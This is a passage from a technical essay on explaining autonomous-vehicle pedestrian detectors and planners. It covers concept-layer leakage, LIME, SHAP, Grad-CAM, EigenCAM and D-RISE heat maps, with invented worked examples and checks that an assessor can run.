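"Causally faithful" describes the scores. The architecture doesn't guarantee that their names are accurate, although readers could easily take the phrase to mean that too.

Tomov writes that the planner in the cone test was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues also suggest, more cautiously, that the planner matched the scene with training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle". Those scenes may have shared other features, such as a particular road layout, and the score might respond to those. With an average precision of 23%, concepts often get high scores in scenes where their names don't apply. The score could then have caused the car to brake without any part of the network representing a vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it rates a scene as similar to the labelled ones.

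The display can also draw attention to the wrong score. It shows the concepts for the chosen path, but the planner's decision depends on how that path compares with the others. Suppose, in an invented case, that R′ multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by 2 and subtracts "close to another vehicle":

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
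| Brake | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 − 0.30 = 1.10 |
| Drive on | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90 |

The car brakes, and the driver sees 70% for "approaching stopped vehicle". But that concept adds 1.40 to both rewards, so it doesn't affect the choice. The whole difference between the rewards comes from the concept shown at 30%.

A scenario label describes a scene, and both paths in this example belong to the same scene. If the scores reflected only what the labels specify, both paths would get the same scores and the planner couldn't choose between them. The gap between 0.30 and 0.50 must therefore reflect some difference between the paths that the label leaves out. That difference may be a sensible one, such as how close each path would bring the car to the other vehicle, but nobody defined or checked it.

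### How unlabelled information gets into a concept

Researchers call this leakage, and they have studied it in concept bottleneck models, the family of designs that CW-Net draws on. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. One part of such a model predicts named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) sets out three ways to train them. Engineers can train the two parts separately, train the concepts first and then fit the second part to their predicted values, or train both at once to minimise

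total error = λ · concept error + answer error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Training both at once rewards the model for slipping useful information into the concept scores. Suppose a model gives "close to cyclist" a score of 0.80 when the cyclist is in the next lane and 0.95 when the cyclist is directly ahead. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part of the model can use the difference.

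Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple task in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). The model had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and answer "yes" if either was true. Nothing could leak when they trained the model's two parts separately and rounded each concept to 0 or 1. But when they trained both parts together and kept the scores as probabilities, the score for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept itself.

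CW-Net also trains its two layers together and uses graded scores. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage. A list of scenario types seems very incomplete as a basis for choosing a path because it leaves out exact distances and speeds. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent leakage but would probably leave many paths tied. Concepts that describe the path, such as "passes within a metre of a cyclist", might work better.

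Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit can predict its concept accurately and still encode other information, a problem called leakage. They propose a training penalty that pushes each unit to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

Overall performance doesn't reveal the problem either, and for a network like CW-Net the reason is mathematical. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that a layer of random, meaningless concepts on top of a frozen network could give competitive accuracy. Suppose the frozen network outputs the numbers 3 and 1, and two meaningless "concepts" record their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. The next layer can recover the first number as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the second as (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so it can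 reach the same decision as the original network whatever the two concepts are called.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible under certain conditions, one of which is having at least as many concepts as there are independent directions in which the network's outputs vary. CW-Net may have too few concepts for full recovery, but it only needs enough information to rank the paths. Its driving scores, within 1% of the original planner's, therefore show that the concept layer keeps the information the planner needs, but not that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

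An assessor can measure leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concept scores. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. For CW-Net, engineers could train the reward layer on the true scenario labels and see how well the car still drove.

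A model with low leakage still needs to be checked to confirm that it predicts the answer from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contained than the true ones. The figure was 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for ECBM, but ECBM's was low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

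### What a pedestrian detector would need

Engineers could apply the same idea to a detector by freezing its feature extractor and calculating each confidence score only from concepts such as "head visible" and "legs visible". The body-part detector described earlier already produces a map of such parts, but it calculates its boxes separately from that map.

For the dusk pedestrian, suppose the scores are 0.8 for a visible head, 0.1 for visible legs and 0.7 for an upright shape. With invented weights of 1.5, 2 and 1 and a constant of −1.7, the total is

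1.20 + 0.20 + 0.70 − 1.70 = 0.40

which converts to a confidence of 0.60. An engineer can see that the legs are the weak point and work out what would happen if their score rose to 0.9. The total would be 2.00 and the confidence 0.88, enough to pass a threshold of 0.75.

The engineer can test this prediction by filming the same person in the same light with pale trousers instead of dark ones. If the "legs visible" score hardly changes, or the upright-shape score changes just as much, the names are misleading. Changing only the lamp post behind the person should not affect the "legs visible" score.

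Labeling data for a pedestrian detector would take far more work than for CW-Net, because CW-Net's scenario labels each cover a whole scene, while a detector needs labels for each person and for the background objects it might confuse with people. The detector should also calculate the concepts before the software applies the detection threshold, so that an investigator can look up the concepts for a pedestrian the car missed.

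A manufacturer might save money by taking concept labels from another dataset or by generating them with a vision-language model, which links images and text. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify a risk in each approach. Concepts learned from one set of images may not carry over to another that looks different. To estimate that risk, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, and the more easily it succeeds, the less they trust the borrowed concepts. Automatic labels do the most harm when their mistakes are consistent, because random mistakes can cancel out. For example, if a labelling model marked "legs visible" on everyone it recognised as a person, the concept would come to mean "person", and the dusk pedestrian's legs score would not help explain the low confidence.

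If a separate branch calculates the size and position of the bounding box from the original features, the concepts explain the detector's confidence but not where it places the person. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts paths that bypass the concepts as a source of leakage when they affect the answer, even though it defends leakage in general. A manufacturer could keep the branch, as long as it states that the concepts don't explain the box's size or position.

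Tomov suggests that technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency. If a rule required only a concept layer, a manufacturer could comply with one whose concepts are badly named. A buyer should also ask for each concept's precision and recall in the conditions where the car will drive, a leakage measurement, and a comparison with a detector whose concept layer is random. If the random version finds just as many pedestrians, the detector's accuracy isn't evidence that the names are right.

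## Explaining a detector with a second, simpler model

A surrogate model is a second, simpler model that engineers fit to imitate the detector and then interpret in its place. Unlike adding a concept layer, this does not require changing the detector. The surrogate is often a sum of scores, one for each part of the image, showing how much that part raised or lowered the output. Assigning these scores is called feature attribution, and the best-known methods for it are LIME and SHAP.

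### Hiding parts of the pedestrian

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). The software divides an image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the original model on every copy and records the scores. It then fits a weighted sum of the visible patches, choosing the numbers that minimise

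error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the original model's score for it, g(z) is the surrogate's score, and π(z) is a weight that grows as the copy gets closer to the original image. LIME also limits how many patches the sum can use, so that a person can read it. In 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

For a small example, suppose the invented pedestrian at dusk consists of two patches, a head and legs. Detector A gives a confidence of 0.60 when both are visible, 0.30 for the head alone, and 0 for the legs alone or for neither. If all four images have equal weight, the best fit is

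score = −0.075 + 0.15 × legs + 0.45 × head

where a part counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. An engineer would read this as saying that the head matters three times as much as the legs. The fit isn't exact. It gives 0.525 for the full image instead of 0.60, and it is also off by 0.075 on each of the other three.

LIME needs a single number to explain, but a detector outputs a list of boxes. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes SODEx, which builds a yes-or-no classifier for each detected object and applies LIME to that classifier. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) instead score each box in the altered image by multiplying its overlap with the original box by the similarity of their class scores, and keep the highest result.

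An explanation can change depending on which of the detector's numbers it refers to. If "pedestrian" is a detector's only class, the similarity in Yamauchi and colleagues' formula is always 1, so a fall in confidence from 0.60 to 0.05 would not change the formula's result as long as the box stayed in place. A manufacturer should therefore state which number its explanation refers to.

### Sharing out the score

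In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of scores, one for each input feature. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which calculates these scores with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

SHAP starts with everything hidden, reveals the parts one at a time, and credits each part with the change in the score when it appears. Since the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For detector A there are only two:

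| Order of appearance | Credit to legs | Credit to head |
|---|---|---|
| Legs, then head | 0 | 0.60 |
| Head, then legs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With M parts, the general formula for part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S appear before i, and the last bracket is the change in the score from adding i to S.

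Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP's scores have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output (after adding a fixed starting value), a missing part scores zero, and a part's score never falls if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. This gives SHAP a firmer mathematical basis than LIME, whose weights they describe as heuristic. But the properties guarantee only that the scores divide the output fairly, not that they predict what the detector will do when something changes, which is what an engineer usually wants to know.

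The number of combinations doubles with each added part. Two parts need 4 images, but 50 parts would need about 10¹⁵, so the software estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a sum as LIME does but uses weights that make the result match the Shapley values.

### One explanation for two detectors

SHAP did poorly against the criteria that Priyadershi and colleagues drew from the safety standards. A second hypothetical detector shows a more basic problem with SHAP.

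| Visible parts | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Legs only | 0 | 0.15 |
| Head only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In detector B, the legs add 0.15 and the head adds 0.45, whichever comes first. SHAP therefore gives these same two values as its explanation for both detectors.

Now suppose the car brakes for any detection with a confidence of at least 0.10, and an umbrella hides the pedestrian's head. Detector B still finds the person, with a score of 0.15, but detector A scores 0 and misses them. An engineer who took "legs 0.15" to mean that the legs alone would be enough would be right about B, but would wrongly expect the car to brake with A. SHAP's calculations are correct, but they reduce three scores to two numbers, which don't show how each detector scores the legs alone.

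In this example, LIME's fitting error would reveal the difference between A and B. With equal weights, LIME's sum matches B perfectly but is off by 0.075 on every image for A. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can estimate the surrogate's fit and show it to the user. A buyer should insist on seeing this estimate, although a poor fit doesn't show what the surrogate has left out.

Yamauchi and colleagues directly measure what is missing, the interaction between two parts. This is what the parts contribute together, minus what each contributes when the other is absent. For A it is 0.60 − 0 − 0.30 = 0.30, and for B it is 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.45 = 0. To see whether this matters in practice, they trained a detector on a set of images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the corner of the object's box. The detector came to rely on both the marker and the object. In their example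 of an aeroplane, existing methods highlighted either the marker alone or nearly the whole box, while their method, which includes interactions, highlighted both cues. A pedestrian detector could come to rely in the same way on a lamp post that often stands beside pedestrians.

Including interactions makes the explanation longer, though. Fifty patches form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a list of them all would be about as hard to read as the detector.

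### Why a simpler model must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that this problem affects every explanation of a black box. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. A surrogate simple enough to be worth having must therefore be wrong for some inputs. Someone who relies on it also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a surrogate simpler than the original model must give a different output for at least one input. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a simpler surrogate matched the original on every input, its program would also compute the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original needs a longer one. The theorem doesn't show where the two models differ or how often, so the disagreements could involve pedestrians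 or only images of random static that no camera will ever record.

A surrogate can have high average agreement with the detector and still be wrong about an important group of pedestrians. Suppose an engineer tests a surrogate on 10,000 image crops, 100 of which show pedestrians in dark clothes at night. The surrogate predicts that the detector will find anyone whose head is visible. This is wrong for those 100 crops, where the detector misses every pedestrian, and right for the other 9,900. The surrogate therefore agrees with the detector 99% of the time but is wrong about everyone in the group that probably worries the assessor most. The manufacturer should report agreement separately for each known triggering condition, which would show 0% agreement for dark clothes at night.

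A surrogate's errors may be concentrated in difficult cases. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but failed to reproduce its improvement over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh didn't test detectors, but they could have the same problem. Manufacturers use neural networks because these networks find pedestrians whom simpler detectors miss, and a surrogate could lose that ability while still agreeing with the network on all the easy cases.

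### The same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can match nearly all of a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

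A surrogate for a pedestrian detector could go wrong in the same way. If most pedestrians in the test images stand near lamp posts, a surrogate might predict the detector's output quite well from the presence of a lamp post, even if the detector ignores lamp posts. LIME is less prone to this error than a surrogate fitted only to recorded images, because it hides the lamp post and runs the detector again. If the detector's score doesn't change, LIME gives the lamp post little weight.

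*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models give the same answer for apparently different reasons. It made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that had made identical predictions. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, and the large differences were between types, such as decision trees and linear models. This is a problem for explaining a neural network with a linear surrogate, because the explanation may partly reflect the type of model chosen as the surrogate.

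### What the scores can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP, a positive score does not reliably mean that increasing a feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

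Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between the detector's score on the dusk image and its average score on the baseline images. The engineer, however, wants to know how the detector responds to small changes in the dusk image. Suppose the brightness of the pedestrian's coat is the only feature that varies, the detector scores 0.60 on the dusk image, and its baseline average is 0.45. The brightness score must then be 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, whether a slightly darker coat would raise the detector's score or make it miss the person.

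The theorem covers any test that uses only these scores to decide between two claims about the model, such as "it reacts to the lamp post" and "it doesn't". It states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of catching the reaction when it exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing a model that doesn't have it. If a test is certain to catch at least 80% of cases, its guarantee against false accusations can't be better than 20%. Ignoring the explanation and guessing would do as well.

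This is a worst case over all the models that a flexible type of network could represent, and real training might produce better-behaved ones. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and some other simple methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The image tests were on individual pixels, which is a harsh test because a network rarely depends much on one pixel. They don't show that the methods would do as badly with a patch the size of a head, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

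Another impossibility result concerns retraining. Heads and shoulders nearly always appear together, so a detector can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated like this, no ranking of their importance can be accurate for each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. Training from different random starting points can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on heads and one that relies more on shoulders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or rank the two features equally. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

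They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. That would help a developer who wants to know what this kind of detector tends to learn. It's less useful to an assessor, because the car runs only one detector, which the average could describe badly. If a ranking changes after a software update, the new ranking may be correct.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) directly compares the SHAP scores of 116 features inside a language model with what happened when the researchers changed those features. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect and no reliable correlation with its direction. Results for a pedestrian detector might be better or worse, but nobody should assume the scores are right without a similar test.

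### When two methods disagree

Trying a second explanation method may not settle an engineer's doubts about the first, because the two may disagree. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the methods disagree. They meant that the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or assigned them opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

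Explanation methods disagree about images too. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) reports a pilot study that compared the regions marked by LIME, SHAP and a heat-map method on microscope images. The average intersection over union was 0.58 across all pairs of methods and 0.54 for LIME and SHAP. Two boxes with an overlap of 0.54 would just count as a match on a pedestrian benchmark, but a reviewer would need closer agreement to tell whether a detector relied on a pedestrian's legs or the kerb behind them.

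*GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how a method fills in the hidden features and how it counts interactions. The two-detector example shows the effect of interactions. LIME normally gives less weight to images with more hidden parts. If each hidden part halves the weight, LIME's scores for detector A become 0.20 for the legs and 0.50 for the head, compared with SHAP's 0.15 and 0.45. LIME and SHAP still agree exactly for detector B, which has no interaction.

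*XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating such a disagreement as a source of insight into the model. Here, the engineer would be right to take it as a warning that A needs the head and legs together. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two methods that miss the same thing will also agree.

The choice of filling can matter as much. A grey patch over dark trousers may add an edge, and the detector might react to it. One version of SHAP avoids this by filling in whatever usually accompanies the visible parts. But as Bilodeau and colleagues note from earlier work, this version can give a large score to a feature that the model doesn't use. If lamp posts usually come with pedestrians, revealing a lamp post makes a pedestrian more likely in the filled-in part of the image. The detector's score then rises, and SHAP attributes the rise to the lamp post. Rudin's recidivism example has the same problem,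 but here it occurs in a method that was meant to query the model.

A manufacturer can therefore try several methods and settings and submit the most reassuring result. It can also deliberately make explanations look innocent, so an assessor shouldn't rely on one that only the manufacturer can produce. A requirement should at least fix the method, the filling and the weights before anyone sees the results.

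### When an approximation is good enough

Rudin's argument shows that a surrogate is wrong somewhere, but an engineer may only need it to be accurate for one image and a few altered versions of it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a completely faithful explanation is usually impossible and aim only for one that holds near the case in question. Rao's results support this aim, since an explanation that only has to be accurate in a limited region can be much simpler than one for the whole model. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) also showed mathematically that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple shape detectors. Pedestrian detectors are much harder to explain, but a method that failed on simple shapes would be useless.

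An explanation that is accurate near one input may not hold for others. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested how well LIME's explanations of approved credit applications predict other approvals, and found false positive rates between 3% and 20% on three datasets. Likewise, an explanation of one pedestrian detection shouldn't be treated as an explanation of how the detector recognizes pedestrians in general.

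An imperfect explanation can still uncover a bug. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, then showed them the same predictions with LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the photographs a second time, because no comparison group did so without explanations. The bug was also unusually simple, though it closely resembles the lamp-post problem.

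Surrogate methods can help explain missed pedestrians when someone has labelled where the person was. *BSED* (2023) applies Shapley values to a detector and uses the correct box as the target, so it works even if the detector found nothing. In one example, it identified pixels that hindered the detection of a missed person, and masking them moved the detector's output closer to the correct box. This avoids the limitation in Florez-Zela's study, which had to leave out every missed pedestrian.

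Several philosophers defend approximation more generally. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science is full of useful idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, and that the task is to separate these from deceptive explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that doctors can work more accurately with a black box if they roughly understand how it behaves, even if the explanation doesn't reproduce its reasoning. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts such explanations if they are labelled as approximate and rigorously tested.

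These replies seem right about developers but are less convincing for an assessor. Engineers can safely use a stopping-distance formula that assumes the road is equally slippery everywhere, because they know what the formula leaves out and roughly how much that matters. Nobody usually knows this about a surrogate of a pedestrian detector.

For a narrow question, testing the detector directly is often better than using a surrogate. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an engineer can find out whether a model reacts to a feature by changing the feature many times and looking at the output. In their example, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false positives. A detector that handles 30 images a second would need about 11 minutes. The number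 of runs grows very quickly if the engineer wants to test every combination of features, so this works only for specific questions.

Whether the detector will still find this person if an umbrella hides their head is a question specific enough to answer from the raw scores. Detector A scores 0 for the legs alone, so the answer is no. LIME and SHAP both had to obtain that score before calculating their explanations. An assessor can ask the manufacturer for these raw scores for a thousand pedestrians in different light, with or without the explanation.

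## Explaining a detection with a heat map

LIME and SHAP can produce a heat map by colouring each patch of the image according to its score, but the usual heat-map methods for detectors don't fit a surrogate. Activation methods combine the detector's internal maps. Masking methods hide random parts of the image and record how the detector's score changes.

### Combining the internal maps

Software can display any channel of a convolutional layer as a picture, because its values are laid out like the image. A layer may have hundreds of channels, and a single heat map has to combine them somehow. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights each channel by its average gradient, which is roughly how much the score would change if the channel's values rose slightly:

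αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here y is the score, Aᵏ is channel k and Z is the number of positions in the grid. For the invented pedestrian at dusk, suppose there are two channels and two positions, one on the pedestrian's head and one on the lamp post. The first channel is 3 at the head and 0 at the lamp post, with a weight of 0.10. The second is 1 at the head and 2 at the lamp post, with a weight of −0.05. The weighted sum is 0.10 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 at the head and 0.10 × 0 − 0.05 × 2 = −0.10 at the lamp post. The method replaces the negative value with zero.

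Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values to show only what supports the class, and they found that this locates objects better. But an engineer who wonders why the confidence is only 0.60 would want to know that the lamp post lowered it, and the map gives the lamp post the same colour as empty road.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image. At that scale the dusk pedestrian, 24 pixels wide and 60 tall, would cover less than two cells across and less than four down. Software usually smooths the map when enlarging it, which hides how little detail it contains.

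Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for networks that describe a whole image. For a detector, a heat map has to show what led to one box among many, and Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that Grad-CAM did this badly. In the detector YOLOv3, it in effect displays one internal map that many detections share, so every similar object lights up. The brightest point fell inside the right box for 52% of detections, compared with 97% for the paper's own masking method. An engineer can spot the problem in a scene with two pedestrians by requesting a map for each and seeing that both maps highlight both people.

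EigenCAM doesn't use the score at all. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange a layer's output as a matrix O, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and calculate

map = O · v₁

where v₁ is the matrix's first principal component, the mix of channels that accounts for the largest share of the activity in the layer. Positions where that mix is strong appear bright. The method needs one forward pass and no gradients, and gives the same map every time.

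Eigen-CAM's heat maps often look convincing. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin used them to draw boxes around the main objects in 50,000 photographs. With the network VGG-16, the error rate was 48%, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM. A map scores well on this test if it matches the object, even if the network's answer did not depend on that object.

### Hiding random parts of the image

D-RISE, a masking method by Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an assessor could run it without seeing the detector's weights. It creates thousands of random masks, each a coarse grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible. It enlarges the masks, shifts them by random amounts and lays each one over the image. It then runs the detector on every masked image and finds the box that best matches the original detection.

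The match depends on how far the boxes overlap, how similar their class scores are and, for some detectors, a separate score for whether the box contains any object. Florez-Zela uses a simpler version for pedestrians:

f = box overlap × confidence

The value of each cell in the heat map is

value = (1 / (N · p)) · Σ fᵢ · Mᵢ

where N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a cell is visible, fᵢ is the score with mask i, and Mᵢ is 1 if mask i leaves the cell visible and 0 if it hides it.

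Four masks are enough to show how this works on the dusk detection. Each mask leaves half of the crop around the pedestrian visible. The scores in this example are invented, and the unmasked crop scores 0.60.

| Visible half | Score |
|---|---|
| Upper | 0.48 |
| Lower | 0.12 |
| Left | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.30 |

These masks divide the crop into four cells. The upper left cell is visible in the first and third images, so its value is (0.48 + 0.30) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.39. The lower left cell is visible in the second and third, so its value is (0.12 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.21. Each right-hand cell has the same value as the cell to its left, so the map is warm at the top and cool at the bottom.

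### What an engineer can conclude from the example

The detection depends more on something in the upper half of the crop than on anything in the lower half, so it is worth checking what happens when an umbrella or a parked van hides the top of a pedestrian.

Each value is the average score of the images in which that cell was visible, so a cell with no influence would get a value near the overall average, 0.30, and not zero. The values aren't shares of the 0.60, since they add up to 1.20.

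The lower cells are below that average, even though revealing the lower half raises the score from 0.48 to 0.60. Their values are low only because one of the two masks that reveal them also hides the head and shoulders. An engineer might therefore wrongly conclude that the legs lower the score. D-RISE largely avoids this problem by hiding each cell independently, but it needs many masks for the effects of the other cells to average out.

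A score of 0.48 also doesn't show what went wrong when the legs disappeared. The detector might have drawn a box that was too short, with an overlap of 0.8 and an unchanged confidence of 0.60, or it might have drawn the box perfectly but with a confidence of 0.48. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software would keep the first detection and discard the second.

The colours can mislead as well. Programs often stretch a map's values to fill the whole colour range, so cells of 0.39 and 0.21 in one map would appear in the same red and blue as cells of 0.301 and 0.299 in another. A manufacturer that submits a heat map should include the numbers behind the colours.

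### Where the evidence is and how the detector uses it

A heat map marks a place in the image but doesn't show how the detector uses it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. Anyone shown only the husky map would probably find it a good explanation, even though it would support the flute label equally well.

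Rudin complains that researchers usually demonstrate their methods only on the correct class. An engineer can also request a map for a wrong class, such as "bicycle" for the pedestrian at dusk. If the two maps match, they don't explain why the detector chose one class over the other. A detector whose only class is "pedestrian" doesn't allow this comparison, so the engineer has to change the image instead.

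In the dusk example, the warm upper cells might reflect the outline of the head and shoulders, the contrast between a dark coat and a lit wall, or the top of the lamp post behind the pedestrian. It would be reassuring if the detector relied on the outline. If it relied on the contrast, it would likely struggle when the wall is dark, and if it relied on the lamp post, that would point to a fault in the training data. To tell which, the engineer could keep the person still and change the coat, the lighting on the wall and the lamp post one at a time.

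### A map that ignores the question

A more basic limitation of EigenCAM is that its formula doesn't include the class or box that the engineer asks about. In an example from *CAManim* (2023), a researcher requests a map for the cat in a picture, and EigenCAM highlights the dog. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise notes that the method doesn't reflect what contributed to the class prediction.

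Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength. When they added noise too faint for people to notice, the network misclassified the objects in the photographs, but EigenCAM's maps stayed almost identical. In another case, the network's top prediction was "dogsled", with a probability of 0.54, but EigenCAM highlighted the collie, which the network had assigned a probability of only 0.13.

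This is useful for locating an object when the final classification is unreliable. It doesn't explain the classification, because the map stayed the same when the classification changed. On a street, a bus might produce the largest share of a layer's activity, and the map would then highlight the bus whichever pedestrian the engineer asked about. Florez-Zela reduces this risk by cropping the image around the pedestrian first. A simple check is to request maps for two different detections in the same uncropped image, which will be identical with EigenCAM.

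### Images the detector was never trained on

D-RISE runs the detector on street scenes with random patches masked out, and no camera records images like these. A fall in the score can therefore mean that the mask hid something important, or that the detector performs poorly on unfamiliar images. Petsiuk and colleagues use masks with soft edges, which probably helps, but parts of the scene are still missing.

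The fill colour matters particularly at dusk. D-RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero, which normally turns them black. Blacking out a nearly black coat changes very little, so the coat may seem unimportant. The lit wall behind it may seem to matter more than the pedestrian, because blacking out the wall removes the contrast that made the person visible. If the map's bright areas move when the engineer repeats the test with a grey or blurred fill, the fill colour partly determined the first map. The engineer can also put the same masks over an empty street, where any pedestrians the detector reports are caused by the masks.

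Cropping also changes the input. In one of the two driving datasets that Florez-Zela used, the weakest third of detections had confidence below 0.164 in the full frame, but their unmasked crops averaged 0.229. A heat map of the crop then explains a different score from the one the planner would have received.

### Settings that change the picture

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes masking methods as sensitive to the size of the hidden regions, the resolution of the masks and random variation in sampling. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks with a 16-by-16 grid for most of their images and a 30-by-30 grid for others, balancing computing time against how good the maps looked. The finer grid produced more speckles because it needs more masks to give a stable result.

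For a small pedestrian, the grid can limit the detail the map shows. A 16-by-16 grid over a whole camera image of 752 by 480 pixels has cells of 47 by 30 pixels, so the dusk pedestrian is half a cell wide and two cells tall. Florez-Zela crops to three times the width and height of the box, here 72 by 180 pixels, and uses an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell is then 9 pixels wide and 22.5 tall, more than a third of the person's height. Using more masks would not let either map separate the head from the shoulders.

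An engineer can detect these effects by repeating the calculation with new random masks and a different grid, and keeping only the features that appear consistently. Florez-Zela averages over five sets of 2,000 masks. The calculation is slow. On a powerful graphics processor, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for 5,000 masks with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. These maps are therefore useful for analysis after a drive but too slow to help a safety driver during it.

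### Explaining a pedestrian the detector missed

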